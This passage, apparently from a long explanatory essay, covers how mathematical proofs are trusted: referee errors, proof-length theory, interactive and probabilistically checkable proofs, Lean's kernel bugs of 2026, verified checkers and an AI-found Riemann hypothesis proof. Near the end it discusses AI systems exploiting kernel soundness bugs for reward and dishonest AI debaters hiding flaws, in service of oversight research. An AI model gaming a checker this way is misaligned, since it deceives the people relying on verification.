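The theorem concerns groups like the even rearrangements of seven cards, meaning those you can produce with an even number of swaps. This group is simple. One of its rearrangements, t, swaps cards 1 and 2 and also cards 3 and 4, so doing it twice puts every card back. The rearrangements in the group that commute with t, meaning that it makes no difference whether you do them before or after t, form a smaller group. This smaller group isn't simple, because you can split off the three rearrangements that only cycle cards 5, 6 and 7 (counting the one that moves nothing). Three is odd, and the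 full group has no odd-sized piece that you could split off in this way. Group theorists call a group unbalanced when some t gives an extra odd-sized piece like this. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, John D. Cook (2026) gives the general definition and explains that the theorem classifies all such groups.

John Walter's 1986 proof of the theorem relied on a false assertion. 虎嗅网 identifies a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), which has just 58,800 elements. Nobody seems to have pointed out the mistake in print for 40 years. The theorem is still true. Axiom's team worked with Lyons and Solomon on a new argument, which builds on ideas Solomon published in 1976 and includes a new theorem about groups.

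Mathematicians were right, both in 1983 and after 2004, that the list of finite simple groups was complete, but both times they were wrong to think they had a complete proof. This mistake did not harm people who used only the theorem. That is reassuring about human testimony in general, though in this case many people had worked on the problem for decades and had strong independent reasons to expect the answer.

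### The Kepler conjecture and the abc conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that the densest way to pack equal spheres is the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and a large amount of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of twelve referees to check it. After years of work, their leader reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it because they had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

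Hales wasn't satisfied with 99% and organised a team to write a formal proof because, according to Computational Complexity, he wanted "to convince the world". A reader of the blog points out that this began before Lean existed, and the team used two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. They finished in 2014, after more than a decade. Hales understood his own proof throughout and could answer the referees' questions, but this did not let them check everything.

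Experts have disagreed much more sharply about the abc conjecture. Take two whole numbers with no common factor, such as 5 and 27, and their sum, 32. The primes that divide at least one of the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. The sum is usually smaller than this product, but here it is slightly larger. According to the conjecture, the sum is rarely much larger. More precisely, for any fixed power above 1, only finitely many such pairs have a sum greater than their product of primes raised to that power.

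In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in four papers totaling more than 500 pages. It used a new theory that he had developed largely on his own, and most number theorists could not follow it. A small group, many of them close to Mochizuki, studied the theory and became convinced. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him and concluded that one essential step had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory and misunderstood it. A journal run by his own institute published the papers in 2021, but few mathematicians changed their minds about the proof.

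The abc dispute is evidence against the idea that having an author makes a proof trustworthy. Mochizuki answered questions at length and taught the theory to others, but leading experts still could not agree on whether one step followed from another. A formal proof could settle this kind of disagreement. If the disputed step passed Lean's checks, Scholze and Stix would have to point to a problem in the definitions or in Lean. If nobody could write the step in Lean, that would count against Mochizuki's argument.

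### What an author adds

Most mathematicians take all of these results on trust, including the formal proofs. Hardly anyone has a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, so most people who believe that Anthropic's proof compiles are relying on reports from Buzzard and the company. But these reports are easier to test than a referee's, because anyone who rents a large enough computer can repeat the check without knowing any number theory. Repeating the referees' work on Wiles's paper takes years of training.

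Trust in people also depends heavily on who they are, while a proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. In 1908 a large cash prize was offered for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic notes that 621 wrong attempts arrived in the first year. Mathematicians can't study every such attempt as carefully as they studied Wiles's, so they use an author's reputation to decide what to read. Buzzard did the same when he ignored the email about the formal proof.

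Still, a human proof has at least one author who understands it, or in the case of the classification, about a hundred who each understood a part. There may be no one who understands even part of an AI proof. That may be a reason to be less confident that the proof is correct, or we may lose only an explanation.

An author's confidence is by itself fairly weak evidence that a proof is correct. Wiles presumably understood his proof better than anyone else in June 1993, but it had a gap. Gorenstein knew the classification as well as anybody when he announced its completion too early. According to Computational Complexity, Scholze later asked for a Lean proof of one of his own theorems to convince himself that it was right.

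Understanding a proof helps more with correctness when the proof turns out to have an error. Wiles and Taylor could repair the proof because they knew what the broken step was meant to achieve and what might replace it. Solomon's ideas from 1976 helped to replace the faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. If a referee found a mistake in an informal proof that nobody understood, it would be hard to tell whether it was a misprint or fatal. People also test an argument when they reuse it. Taylor and others extended Wiles's method to many more curves after 1995, and they would probably have run into problems if the method had been unsound.

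Most of these advantages matter less once a program has fully checked a proof, because no gaps remain to repair. The checker or the statement it checked could still be faulty, and someone who understood the proof might notice, for example because the argument seemed too easy. Machines can also reuse formal results, and Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formalisations are now "robust enough to be built upon". So when a program has fully checked a proof, the lack of a human author mainly means a loss of explanation, and it lowers confidence only slightly. It is a serious reason to doubt an AI proof that is written in ordinary prose and that no program has checked.

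A machine-found proof could leave much unexplained. Buzzard still has work to do on his own project, partly because he promised a document that lets people explore the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one. The two giant formal proofs of 2026 are easy cases because both follow arguments that people had already written for other people, so anyone who finds the Lean code unreadable can go to the papers and books. If an AI system found a proof of P ≠ NP by itself, there might be no papers or books that explain it.

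One could ask the AI to explain its proof, and Anthropic's excerpts from the Fermat run include something close to this. About five hours after the agents had proved the part that depends on Mazur's work, a human reviewer's remark led Claude to check which of Mazur's arguments it had used. Claude had to reread its finished proof to find out, and concluded that it had followed Mazur's 1977 paper rather than the 1978 one that people usually cite. A student would hope for roughly this kind of answer from an author. But Lean had checked only the proof, not Claude's account of it, and Anthropic notes that it has not independently verified the mathematical claims in these excerpts.

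## What theory says about long proofs and cheap checking

P ≠ NP takes one line to state once you have the definitions, but a statement that short may have no short proof. Logicians can construct examples whose shortest proofs are far longer than that of the classification of finite simple groups.

### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Consider this sentence, S:

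*This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.*

The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to turn such self-referring sentences into ordinary statements about numbers, by giving every formula a code number. We can work out whether S is true:

1. Suppose S had a proof with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Then S would be false.
2. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and Peano arithmetic is strong enough to reproduce any finite calculation. So there would also be a proof that S is false, and the axioms would contradict themselves.
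3. So if the axioms are consistent, S has no proof that short, which makes S true.
4. S does have a longer proof. Only finitely many strings have fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, so you could list them all and verify that none of them is a proof of S.

Nobody could ever write down the proof in step 4, or any other proof of S in Peano arithmetic, because each has more symbols than the visible universe has particles. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) puts the number of particles below 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰).

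Yet steps 1 to 3 convinced us in a few lines. They assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that you can't prove this from its axioms. If you add consistency as a new axiom, steps 1 to 3 become a short formal proof of S.

This is an example of Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, explains that Gödel compared Peano arithmetic with a stronger system that also covers sets of whole numbers. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of some length k in the stronger system, while its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is longer than f(k). Gödel measured length in steps rather than symbols, and he never published a proof. Andrzej Mostowski proved a version for symbols in 1952, as did Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971.

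S is an artificial sentence, but Harvey Friedman found examples that don't refer to themselves. One concerns lists of trees (networks without loops) in which the first tree has at most 11 nodes, the second at most 12, and so on. If the list is long enough, one of the trees must fit inside a later one, in a precise sense that allows branches to stretch. Peano arithmetic can prove that some length is always enough. The proof is short in the stronger system, but in Peano arithmetic it needs at least A(1000) symbols, where A(0) = 1 and each later value is 2 to the power of the one before. The sequence starts 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next number has 19,729 digits.

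Friedman also studied a more useful kind of statement, "no proof of a contradiction from these axioms has n symbols or fewer". Each of these statements, unlike full consistency, can be proved from the axioms themselves, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to rule out. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews how long the proofs of these statements must be. In 1979 Friedman proved that they need at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. Pudlák later proved that a polynomial number of symbols is enough for many standard systems. For a suitable way of writing proofs, he then narrowed the required length to between about n/(log n)² and a constant multiple of n.

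The statement is short because writing n in binary takes only about log n digits. The proof is therefore exponentially longer than the statement, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ has 333 binary digits, but the proof for n = 10¹⁰⁰ needs roughly 10⁹⁵ symbols, assuming the unstated constant is one.

The lower bound uses the same trick as S. Steps 1 to 3 derive a sentence like S from "there is no short contradiction", and the derivation adds little length. A short proof that there is no short contradiction would therefore give a short proof of S, but S has no short proof. The upper bound is more surprising, since listing every string of n symbols would take exponentially many steps. You can avoid the list by defining truth for formulas of limited length, showing that the axioms are true and that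 the rules preserve truth, and concluding that no proof of limited length ends in 0 = 1.

These bounds apply when the proof uses the same axioms you are vouching for. Pudlák conjectures that with sufficiently weaker axioms, no polynomial number of symbols is enough. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a sceptic who trusts only weak axioms. If the conjecture is true, any proof you show her will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so it may not persuade her to stop looking for one. The conjecture implies P ≠ NP, so proving it would be at least as big an achievement as settling P versus NP.

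### Whether P versus NP is such a theorem

None of this gives much reason to expect that P ≠ NP has only long proofs. S has no short proof because it is about its own proofs, and the finite consistency statements need long proofs because of their connection to sentences like S. Nobody has found a comparable reason why a proof about P versus NP must be long. The usual axioms might also not settle the question either way, but then there would be no long proof to check.

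The length of a proof also depends on the axioms. Lean's axioms are much stronger than those of Peano arithmetic, and you can use them to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so S has a short proof in Lean. A version of S about Lean's own proofs would not have a short proof in Lean.

The closest known results concern proofs of circuit lower bounds in restricted proof systems. You can write a lower bound for one fixed number of inputs as a single logical formula, then ask how long its proof must be. Polynomial calculus resolution is a fairly weak proof system that derives new polynomial equations from old ones. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in arithmetic modulo 2, this system has no polynomial-size proofs of superpolynomial lower bounds for algebraic circuits, whichever polynomial the circuits are supposed to compute.

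However, the same researchers found that a stronger system does have polynomial-size proofs of some recent lower bounds for fixed-depth circuits that compute the permanent. Jan Krajíček and Alexander Razborov have conjectured, but not proved, that an even stronger system, Extended Frege, has no polynomial-size proof of any superpolynomial lower bound for Boolean circuits. Even if they are right, a Lean proof of P ≠ NP could be short, because it could use principles that Extended Frege lacks and cover all input lengths in one general argument instead of one formula at a time.

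### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

The answer to P versus NP also affects how hard it is to find proofs. Gödel (1956) raised this in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which came to light only around 1989. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, argues that the letter can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question.

Gödel considered a machine that takes a formula F and a number n and decides whether F has a proof of n symbols. He wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the best possible machine needs on the hardest formula, and asked how fast φ(n) grows. If n is 10,000 and formulas use 50 different symbols, the number of strings to try has 16,990 digits. If φ(n) were about n², the machine would need only about 100 million steps, which takes a modern computer less than a second.

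In that case, Gödel wrote, a machine could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. You would pick n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. He considered this "completely within the realm of possibility" for two reasons. The only lower bound he could see for φ(n) was a multiple of n, a bound that Buss proved decades later, and some problems about finite objects do have methods this much faster than trying everything.

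Deciding whether a statement has a short proof is NP-complete, so a machine like Gödel's would show that P = NP, and a practical algorithm for any NP-complete problem could do much the same job as his machine. When the Clay Institute announced its seven million-dollar prizes in 2000, complexity theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would win all seven, because you could use it to solve the other six. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) repeats the joke, with the condition that the formal proofs are not too long. Such an algorithm could not help with Friedman's theorem about trees in Peano arithmetic, because the proof is too long to write down.

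A practical proof of P = NP would provide an algorithm for finding mathematical proofs, but Cook warned that those proofs might be unreadable. He suggested that if someone could write a fast program that recognises intelligible proofs, the same algorithm could search for a proof that also passes that test. He noted that it is unclear to what extent such a program could be written.

Buss offers an argument against Gödel's optimism that rests on two premises. The first is that discovering mathematical truths is inherently hard for people and machines, even working together. The second is that some of this difficulty lies in deciding whether a statement has a proof of some moderate length n. Buss concludes that no machine can reliably answer all such questions quickly. The first premise was easier to accept in 2021, when Buss gave the talk, than it is now. Fortnow had not imagined that within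 five years AI systems would find proofs themselves rather than fill in the details of his own. But φ(n) depends on the hardest formula for each length, so it could still grow exponentially even if an AI system found the proofs that mathematicians most want.

### Checking a proof by asking questions

Could you check a proof that is far too long for you to read? In the mid-1980s, computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time questions a prover who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier can toss coins. Without them, the prover could predict every question and write out all the answers in advance, so the conversation would be no better than an ordinary written proof.

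Arora and Barak (2007) introduce the idea with a taste test in their textbook *Computational Complexity*. Marla tells Arthur that she can distinguish Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in which cup. She then tastes both and tells him which is which. If she can't taste the difference, she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time, and a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance, or about one in a quadrillion, of being right 50 times in a row. After 50 correct answers, Arthur is convinced that she can tell the drinks apart, even though he can't.

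The same idea works for a mathematical claim. Two networks of friends have the same pattern, or are "isomorphic", if renaming the people in one would give you the other. If they are isomorphic, the list of who corresponds to whom is a short proof. If they aren't, no known kind of short proof works in every case. Telling whether two networks are isomorphic is also an unusual problem, because nobody has shown it to be either in P or NP-complete (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, *Graph Isomorphism*).

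Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof that two networks are not isomorphic. Each round goes like this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. She shuffles the names in it at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover tells her which of the two networks she started from.
4. She accepts the round if he is right, and rejects the whole proof if he is wrong.

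Suppose the first network is a chain of four people, in which A knows B, B knows C and C knows D. In the second, A knows the other three, who don't know each other. Both have three friendships. After any shuffle, the prover can look for somebody with three friends, so he can always tell which network the verifier chose. Now suppose he is lying and the second network is also a chain, with the people in a different order. There are 12 ways to put four names on a chain, and after the shuffle each is equally likely whichever network the verifier chose. The message therefore contains no information about her coin, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess.

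The verifier could compare networks of four people herself. With thousands of people, she may have no practical way to do so, but she can still easily toss a coin and shuffle the names. If the networks are isomorphic, the prover has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds, and about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of passing 100.

If she follows the rules, she also learns only that the prover can answer, because she already knows the right answer in every round. Goldreich and colleagues showed that this claim has a zero-knowledge proof, meaning one from which even a verifier who breaks the rules learns nothing except that the claim is true. Assuming that secure encryption exists, they proved the same for every claim of the kind that defines NP. "This statement has a formal proof of at most a million symbols" is such a claim. So someone with a Lean proof of P ≠ NP could in principle convince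 you that they have it without revealing any of it. You would have excellent evidence that P ≠ NP but no explanation of why, which is an even purer case of what Fortnow asked his readers to imagine.

### Checking a few random bits

Random spot checks can verify a long written proof, even with no prover to question, if the proof is first rewritten so that any error spreads to many parts of it. Without that rewriting, spot checks will usually miss a single wrong step.

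Fortnow worked on checking long proofs 35 years before his blog post about Lean. He, László Babai, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy had in mind the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proofs were too long for one person to check. They showed that a computer can turn any formal proof into a "transparent proof" in polynomial time. A checker that makes random choices can then verify the transparent proof in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the proof's length.

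Their method relies on polynomials. Suppose a proof is a list of 1,000 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 takes those values at the points 1 to 1,000. The prover writes down that polynomial's values at a million points. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 999 points, so changing even one of the original numbers changes at least 999,001 of the million values. Someone who compares the tables for the original and changed proofs at a single random point will almost certainly see a difference. Computers use remainders modulo a large prime so the numbers stay small. A dishonest prover could still write down values that don't come from any such polynomial, or encode a proof that breaks the rules, so the full method includes random tests for both.

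The same result covers computations in general. A reliable checker would be tiny, so people could inspect it carefully once and then use it for everything. Babai and colleagues wrote that "a single reliable PC" could monitor a herd of supercomputers running powerful but unreliable software on untested hardware. The situation with AI provers today is similar, because nobody needs to trust the system that produced a proof as long as they can trust the small program that checks it. However, Lean's kernel reads every step, so it doesn't need these methods.

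In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Szegedy, building on work by Arora and Shmuel Safra, reduced the number of bits that the checker must read to a constant. This is the PCP theorem, short for probabilistically checkable proofs. For any formal proof there is a rewritten version, at most polynomially longer, with these properties:

- If the original proof is correct, the rewritten one always passes.
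- If the theorem has no proof of the required length, then whatever the prover writes down, the checker rejects it with a probability of at least 1/2 after reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits.

The number of bits read in each round is the same for a proof of one page and a proof of a trillion pages. Suppose it is 20. A false proof has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one round, about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten, and about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of passing a hundred, which read only 2,000 bits in total. Even if each round had only a 10% chance of catching a false proof, the chance of missing it would fall to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, after a hundred rounds, and to about 1 in 10³⁰ after 656. This uncertainty comes only from the checker's random choices, so it doesn't matter how clever or dishonest the prover is. The 99% certainty that the referees of Hales's proof reported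 was instead a judgement about an argument they had partly checked.

It is hard to tell from the early theorems whether any of this is practical. In the 1991 construction, you choose a number ε above zero. A proof of length L grows to at most about L^(1+ε), and the checker's time is log L to a power proportional to 1/ε. The Pythagorean triples proof had about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. If we set ε to 0.1 and all the unstated constants to one, it would grow about 33-fold, to 6,600 terabytes, and the checker would need around 10¹⁷ steps, more than it would take to read the original proof.

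Later methods are much more practical. Micali, in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, showed how any computation could come with a short certificate of its correctness, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that descendants of this idea are already widely used. Such a certificate could one day spare people the huge machine that Buzzard had to borrow for Fermat's Last Theorem. But it protects only against cheats with limited computing power, and it rests on cryptographic assumptions that would fail if P = NP had a practical algorithm, so it is poorly suited to certifying a proof that such an algorithm exists.

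All of these methods need the exact statement of the theorem. A checker that reads only a few bits can't detect that someone has changed "n greater than 2" to "n greater than 20" in Fermat's Last Theorem, so it could accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Babai and colleagues solve this by requiring the statement to be written in an error-correcting code, in which any two different statements differ in a large fraction of their symbols. The checker can read all of a short statement, but they expected self-contained statements to be long because they must include the definitions and axioms. The code prevents a mix-up between two formal statements, but it can't show that the people who wrote the statement meant something else.

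The random bits also don't show why the theorem is true. They are values of a polynomial at arbitrary points, and reading more of them wouldn't help. The rewritten proof is harder for a person to follow than the original, because the property that makes errors easy to catch also spreads every idea in the original across the whole text.

Some claims, such as an AI system's informal account of how its proof works, have no formal version to rewrite. To check these, AI safety researchers have borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, usually a person. Experiments summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong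 answer half the time. But a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that one system should split its argument into smaller claims while the other only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and give methods that need only one system. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) adds that people control the AI system they are questioning, so they can return it to an earlier point in the conversation, which an ordinary verifier can't do with a prover. One guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove covers tasks where a few wrong human judgements don't change the result, so checking a sample is enough. It would not normally cover an informal proof of P ≠ NP, because one wrong step can ruin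 the proof.

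## How software checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read

Mathematicians accepted the most famous AI proof of 2026 after software checked it, without debates or random spot checks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, though nobody had read it. They relied on Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some of which developers had written after problems with the kernel that summer.

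### How the kernel checks a step

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

`theorem demo : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", proves that anything equals itself, so the kernel has to confirm that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. It can do this from the definition of addition, which has two rules. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the successor of b (the next number after b) to a gives the successor of a + b. So:

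1. 2 + 0 is 2.
2. 2 + 1 is the successor of 2 + 0, which is 3.
3. 2 + 2 is the successor of 2 + 1, which is 4.

If you change the 4 in the theorem to a 5, the kernel rejects the proof because the left side still comes to 4.

Longer proofs combine earlier results. In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" works like a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If h is such a function and p is a proof of A, then "h p" is a proof of B. To check this step, the kernel only has to confirm that p proves exactly the statement A. This is Hilbert's rule for combining two lines. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an enormous expression made of small steps like this one, along with definitions that the kernel also has to check.

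People and AI systems rarely write such expressions by hand. They write commands like "simplify this", and another part of Lean tries to build the expression. Bugs in that part or mistakes by a language model need not let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks the finished expression. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura calls everything that builds these expressions "untrusted by design".

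Lean does let people leave gaps. If you write `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean accepts the theorem provisionally and prints a warning. This is useful for unfinished work, but `sorry` will also "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5. You can do the same thing by declaring 2 + 2 = 5 as a new axiom, which the kernel allows because the choice of axioms is up to the user. To catch both tricks, you can ask Lean to list every axiom that a theorem depends on. A normal theorem uses at most three:

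- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets you treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as equal.
- `Classical.choice` lets you pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Any axiom beyond Lean's standard three is a reason for suspicion. On Lean's discussion forum, Rute (2025) wrote that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". A change in which of the standard three a proof depends on is usually harmless. For example, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about even numbers that started to depend on `Classical.choice` between Lean 4.35 and 4.36, because Lean used a different proof of a basic fact from its library.

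Sonny's small website, *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, shows how much these checks catch. Sonny built seven tiny Lean files that all compile, though six are dishonest. Five of the six seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the other that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposed two of them, and rerunning the kernel caught a third, which had skipped it. The other three had changed what the symbols or words in the statement meant, which only someone who read the statement and its definitions could detect.

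The kernel is a program and can have bugs, so Lean can export a finished proof as plain data for other programs to check. Lean's developers (2026) list the official kernel, written in C++, alongside independent ones such as nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. A false proof is less likely to get past both the less the two programs have in common. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena.

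### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard set out on Xena how to judge Lean code that an AI system has written. OpenAI had recently released its 722 manuscripts, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and people had drawn opposite conclusions. Some thought the Lean code proved that those papers were correct. Others thought it showed very little, because the kernel had just had a serious bug and AI systems sometimes cheat to get their reward. Buzzard argued that Lean code is good evidence once someone has answered four questions:

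1. Does the headline statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not one that only looks the same?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

A person has to answer the question about meaning, which can be difficult if the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. Compiling is simple in principle, but it means running AI-written code that could in theory delete your files, so Buzzard does it in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer). For many of OpenAI's results, nobody had yet answered all four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect that any would fail.

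For the last two questions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Buzzard recommended comparator, which he had also run on the Fermat proof. According to its documentation from Lean, comparator takes two files. The challenge file states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and can be kept short enough for people to read. The solution file contains the AI system's proof. Comparator checks that the solution proves the statement in the challenge, with every word in it meaning the same thing, and that it uses only permitted axioms. It also runs the kernel, and its "paranoid" mode adds several independent checkers. So people can check a long proof without reading it, provided they read the challenge file.

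### The kernel bug of July 2026

Breitner recalls that people had found very few bugs that could make Lean accept a false theorem before AI systems became good at looking for them. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July describe one such bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was fairly harmless because it needed hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already get a false theorem accepted in simpler ways.

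A more serious bug appeared three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it's even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it's odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

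The bug was in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Lean lets you define a new kind of object by saying how to build it. You could define a tree, for example, as a point with a list of smaller trees attached to it. The kernel translates a nested definition like this into a simpler one. If the definition had a parameter that the building rules never mentioned, the translation dropped it, and the kernel never checked what someone had put there. With nonsense in that position, you could get the kernel to accept a proof of False, which should have no proof. Everything follows from False, so the same trick could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture, P = NP and P ≠ NP. The part of Lean that processes ordinary code caught the nonsense, so you needed a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

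On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later. According to Lean's notes on the fix (2026), someone could have exploited the bug even against comparator.

Nanoda did check the position that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the official kernel's bug became known, but the version that accepted Kumar's proof predated the fix. The proof got past both checkers by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the position that the official kernel didn't check. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

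De Moura concluded that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed two different bugs at once, but that people must keep them up to date. But Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He also thought that Lean's kernel does too much. Other proof assistants, such as HOL Light, start from a few simple principles and build complicated definitions from them outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction.

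Soon after Paulson wrote, OpenAI's Daniel Selsam used a security-focused AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But later Lean release notes describe another bug that allowed a proof of False, which nanoda also accepted. Two programmers working from the same description of Lean's logic can make the same mistake, so each extra checker adds less assurance than it would if the errors were unrelated.

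An AI system that is rewarded whenever its proof passes might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem. Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz case that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use the remaining flaws to prove something false. But Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly asked to.

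A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would make mathematicians suspicious, because extensive testing has never found a counterexample. Complexity theorists might be slower to look for a bug if they were given a false proof that P ≠ NP, because most of them already believe the result.

### Checkers that come with a proof

You can largely rule out bugs of this kind by proving that the checker never accepts a false theorem. Breitner started on this on 30 July, two days after Gopinathan's report. He first tried a checker that justified its every step within set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow. His next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that its method is sound, so it doesn't need to justify each step. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura says that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof,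 under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof interprets everything in Lean as a set. Each statement stands for a set, and any proof of the statement stands for a member of that set. False stands for the empty set, which has no members. If con-leche accepts a proof of a statement, the corresponding set has a member, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False unless set theory itself is inconsistent. This guarantee covers programming mistakes in the checker as well as possible flaws in Lean's logic. The checker is also fast, getting through all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

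Con-leche could still go wrong if Lean's compiler, which turns its code into a running program, had a bug. So Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A false proof that got past con-leche because of such a bug would probably not get past con-ron too, since Rust has a different compiler. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have hidden a mistake in that proof. But the soundness proof is about a single program, and people can study it separately from any theorem the program later checks.

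### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of the others. You would then expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. The hypothesis is that the difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number you have counted to, which is 1,000 here.

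Number theorists usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers in a standard way. The points where the function equals zero determine how the primes deviate from the expected count. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s isn't 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

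Alpöge's release had five headline theorems. One was Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the others included the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. According to Torres, Quanta Magazine reported that Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts, whereas OpenAI had obtained most of its October results from a single prompt. The code filled 175,187 files, about seven times the size of Mathlib. Unlike the even longer formal classification of finite simple groups, it did not follow a published proof.

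*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written proof as about 60,000 pages. One person reading ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 24 years to finish it. Alpöge suspected that most of the material was unnecessary. He had originally said that he had not released a paper because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated that figure, which he admitted three days later was a "joke".

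### One day of checks

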